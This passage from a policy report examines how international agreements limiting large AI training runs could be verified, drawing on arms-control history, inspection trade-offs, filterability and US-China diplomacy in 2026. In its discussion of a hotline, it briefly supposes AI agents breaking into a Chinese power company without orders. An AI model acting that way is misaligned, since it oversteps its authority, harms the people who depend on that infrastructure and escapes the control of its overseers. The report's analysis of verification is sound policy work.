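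If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the state would have to switch them off. A shutdown is much easier to verify than any computation, because the power use of ten thousand H100s would fall from about 10 megawatts to almost nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point.

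A partial shutdown might be enough for the declaration rule. If the state switched off seven thousand of the ten thousand chips, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 98 days instead of a month. Inspectors would have more time to investigate an anomaly, and the site could keep serving some of its customers.

Military and intelligence sites would be harder to cover this way. The draft would let states limit foreign inspectors' access there and use more automated checks instead. But a rival would probably suspect those sites most, and MIRI's researchers themselves think chip owners could bypass today's automated monitoring.

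A state that has switched its chips off could also switch them on again. If it expelled the inspectors and restarted all ten thousand, the other parties would know at once, but they would have only about a month to respond before a new training run passed 10^25 FLOP.

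## Would rival states accept the inspection this requires?

A state with no intention of cheating could still refuse to sign an agreement because it did not want foreign inspectors in its data centres. The same machines may run a company's most valuable models, an intelligence agency's analysis and a military programme, and an inspector checking compliance might learn about all three.

### Why honest states refuse inspectors

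A common explanation for the rarity of arms control is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reply that a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. States refuse because inspectors would also see things that a rival could use in a war or an arms race. In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, an agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the level of access falls between two limits:

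access needed to deter cheating ≤ access agreed ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow

Deterring a state from cheating takes a higher chance of detection if a secret programme could succeed quickly or bring a large advantage. States will accept less inspection if it exposes their military weaknesses. Suppose that deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection, but that inspections thorough enough to provide more than 50% would show a rival where to attack. No agreement is possible, although both sides would gain from one. An inspection instrument that exposed less might raise the 50% limit to 70% and make an agreement possible.

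Iraq is the most damaging example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. They wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security service that had concealed the programmes and also protected Saddam from assassination. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. An AI agreement that treated every refusal of access as a violation could lead to the same mistake.

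Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. States could follow the naval treaties and limit only what outsiders can see, such as the construction of very large data centres. They could then avoid admitting inspectors, but they would not learn what their rivals' data centres were computing.

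The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

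Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the scientific and commercial benefits that states may lose if they limit AI training. Giving up weapons, by contrast, mainly saves states money. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge the general problem with an example from the 1920s and 1930s, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have made armies easier to limit but would have badly harmed the civilian economy.

### Where AI data centres fall

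*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classified 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspection reveals beyond what it is meant to check.

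| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles and space rockets from 1970: agreements with few obstacles to monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites from 1970: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used by both militaries and civilians, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The only agreement they found on such technologies was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no international inspection system. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the United States was unwilling to let Soviet inspectors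 close enough to tell the difference.

They place AI in the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and both sectors will use AI widely. This is a strong argument against a ban on military AI, but a weaker one against a limit on large training runs, since inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for a hospital or an army. For such a limit, AI data centres are somewhere in the middle of the first scale, because satellites can find a large one but a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside. Data centres are close to the difficult end of the second scale.

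States could make their data centres easier to inspect. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 partly because inspectors would have had to tell the missiles from the space rockets. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos, which American analysts could distinguish from space-launch sites without inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. Inspectors would then have fewer chances to see secret work, though armed forces would lose the convenience of sharing commercial computers.

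The dead zone is only a pattern, drawn from five technologies that Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves. They accept that politics and the balance of power also affect whether states reach agreement.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, retold the episode in War on the Rocks in August 2026 as a warning to people designing AI agreements.

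Science could not settle the number of inspections, as an invented example shows. Suppose that seismometers recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and that ten were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 50% chance of finding at least one test with three visits and an 81% chance with seven. Whether either figure is good enough depends on political judgements about how dangerous ten secret tests would be, how much the other side fears exposure and what else its inspectors might see during their visits. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

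Opponents of the nuclear test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Supporters answered that this would be difficult and that the country might be caught. Both sides made technical points, but the science did not determine how much proof either should require. Governments would face similar choices over an AI agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. One government might accept that risk under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, while another might reject the agreement because of it.

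*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that governments find it harder to set aside worst-case scenarios when a technology could have grave consequences, and says that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* makes a similar argument about AI and points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, opened only part of each arsenal to inspectors. States might likewise submit only their most dangerous models for testing, but they would first have to agree which models those were, and each would worry about any the other had left out.

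### When better monitoring reveals more

New technology can replace some inspectors, but it can also reveal more than they would. Suppose 100 data centres report every hour how many of their chips are busy. In a year they would produce 876,000 readings, none containing code or model weights. A rival could still use them to work out when a laboratory runs its largest experiments, how often its equipment fails and how quickly the country could divert computers to a war. It could also keep the readings and analyse them again with better AI in five years.

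Daley argues that this can set off a vicious circle. The inspected state worries about what its data might reveal and provides less, so the other side becomes less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to this uncertainty and demand closer monitoring, which worries the inspected state even more. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement less likely.

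Daley's main remedy is "filterability", separating evidence of compliance from everything else. Designers would state in advance what each instrument could reveal beyond the agreed claim, then test how much leaked when someone repeated the check many times or combined the results with other data. The Verifier would have to delete data after a set period, and the inspected state could audit what the Verifier had collected, kept and passed on. Daley expects filterability to slow the circle but not break it, and considers it unproven against a hostile state.

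*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) describes two limits on inspection. First, the evidence of compliance may be the very information a state wants to keep secret. For example, an enemy could use a list of military bases to choose targets. A registry of data centres would have the same problem, though satellites can already find the largest ones. Second, a state that wants to prove its sensor collects only the agreed data may have to reveal how the sensor works.

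### The designers' reply

Harack, who led the Oxford report on a neutral data centre, thinks software can ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy better than human inspectors can (*AI Verification*, 2026). Inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can read a program's code before it runs to make sure it releases only a verdict, as in confidential re-runs on a trusted cluster. Harack thinks current technology is good enough to start checking commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

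Even a secure system can check only what its designers know how to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector, used under the 1987 missile treaty, that told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. Experts on both sides could check its readings against an objective standard, but no comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will cause harm. This objection is weaker for rules about the number of chips or the size of a training run, because both sides can measure these too.

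A convincing test of these systems would cover both kinds of failure at once. One team, with the skills of a state intelligence agency, would hide a forbidden training run in a data centre. Another would act as a dishonest Verifier and try to extract a secret planted among the operator's files. The system would pass only if it exposed the run and protected the secret, even after months of repeated checks. Daley wants such tests to have agreed threat models, disclosed funding, independent replication and margins of error. The government-funded red team at Lucid Computing's test site could provide some of this. The strongest evidence would be a government's willingness to use the system on one of its own classified clusters.

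Rivals could begin developing and testing verification methods before they agree on any limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such methods, which states later included in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Panda and McKeon also propose an exchange between verification experts.

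### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of such tools. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that companies and countries may need a way to slow the automation of AI research but are under too much competitive pressure to do so alone. It had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

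The statement asks for the means to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own training. He also talked to the White House about tools for pacing development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

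After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. He was just as doubtful about openness. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. Daley would expect this attitude from a leader who believes that an advantage in AI could last. The country in front has the most to lose from the warning that monitoring gives a rival.

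China's public statements are warmer but equally vague about inspection. In its account of the September summit, China said AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. The dialogue agreed there was due to continue by November, but a second article in War on the Rocks (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel restrains development.

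Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi repeated that AI should always remain under human control. Trump told leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Beijing no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

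On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The independent checks could range from company audits to visits by foreign inspectors. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and the United States and China are both members, so the proposal would at least reach the two governments that matter most.

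### Starting with notification

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. In 1963, the year the talks on a full test ban failed, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. The United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The two countries added an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 and centres for reducing nuclear risks in 1987. In 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber crises. These measures exposed few secrets, so they largely avoided the trade-off that makes inspections difficult.

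An AI hotline could be useful for the same reason. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Washington would need a quick way to say that it had not launched an attack. The Straits Times reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour a regular exchange between technical experts in which neither side makes concessions. They would leave out export controls and postpone discussion of red lines until the two countries trusted each other more.

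AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, concludes from the arms control record that AI rules would be most feasible if they began with light verification. Laboratories could also voluntarily use secure chips to prove particular claims, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests this practice could grow into a formal agreement.

Critics can fairly object that a hotline carries only what a government chooses to say, so it would not reveal a secret training run. States can also easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European confidence-building agreement. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants talks to aim for some limits on both countries' AI.

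*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that monitoring will become harder the longer AI capabilities advance before an agreement. If governments spent three years on exchanges and only then began developing secure hardware, much smaller clusters might have become dangerous by then.

Some doubt that stronger agreements would work either. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider essential. It adds that the US government often avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process. Better sensors would not solve that second problem, since a government can ignore clear evidence.

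Notification is most useful as a first step if the other side can check some of it. For example, the two countries could announce new data centres above 100 megawatts and compare each other's announcements with satellite images. Neither would have to admit an inspector, and a false announcement would be an early warning. Meanwhile, they could develop and test more intrusive methods, so the tools would be ready if either government changed its mind. Sudden political change has sometimes made agreements possible, according to Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution nevertheless considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

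### Who would control the monitoring

A system that protected the American and Chinese governments' secrets could still give them too much power over everyone else. Under the MIRI draft treaty, for example, a developer in India or Brazil might need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run. If the chips also needed licences to keep working, whoever controlled the licences could use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

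Leading developers could benefit too, because they can afford compliance staff and secure facilities more easily than small rivals can. A cap that permitted existing models but prevented newcomers from training better ones would also protect their position. In July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. Meta competes for the same customers, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but that does not reduce the danger of such control.

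Governments might also use the system against their own citizens. Records of who uses large computers, and for what, could help them watch journalists, opposition groups or companies they disliked. How many people are monitored depends heavily on the threshold. A rule for training runs above 10^26 FLOP would affect only a few organisations, but monitoring every cluster of more than sixteen H100s would include universities and small businesses. The strict limits that best account for improvements in algorithms would also require the most surveillance.

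An unmonitored race could concentrate power as well. Harack suggests that superintelligence could give the state that controlled it a decisive and permanent military advantage. Verification might help prevent that, but an agreement that restricted companies and exempted armies would leave the most powerful systems under government control.

Several design choices would limit the danger. The system could report violations but have no power to switch off chips. It could also delete records after a fixed period and release only verdicts on agreed claims. States other than the United States and China could share control of the keys and appoint some of the inspectors, and national courts could hear complaints from companies and citizens. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence and signed the July statement, wrote that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad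 implementation can make things worse", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.
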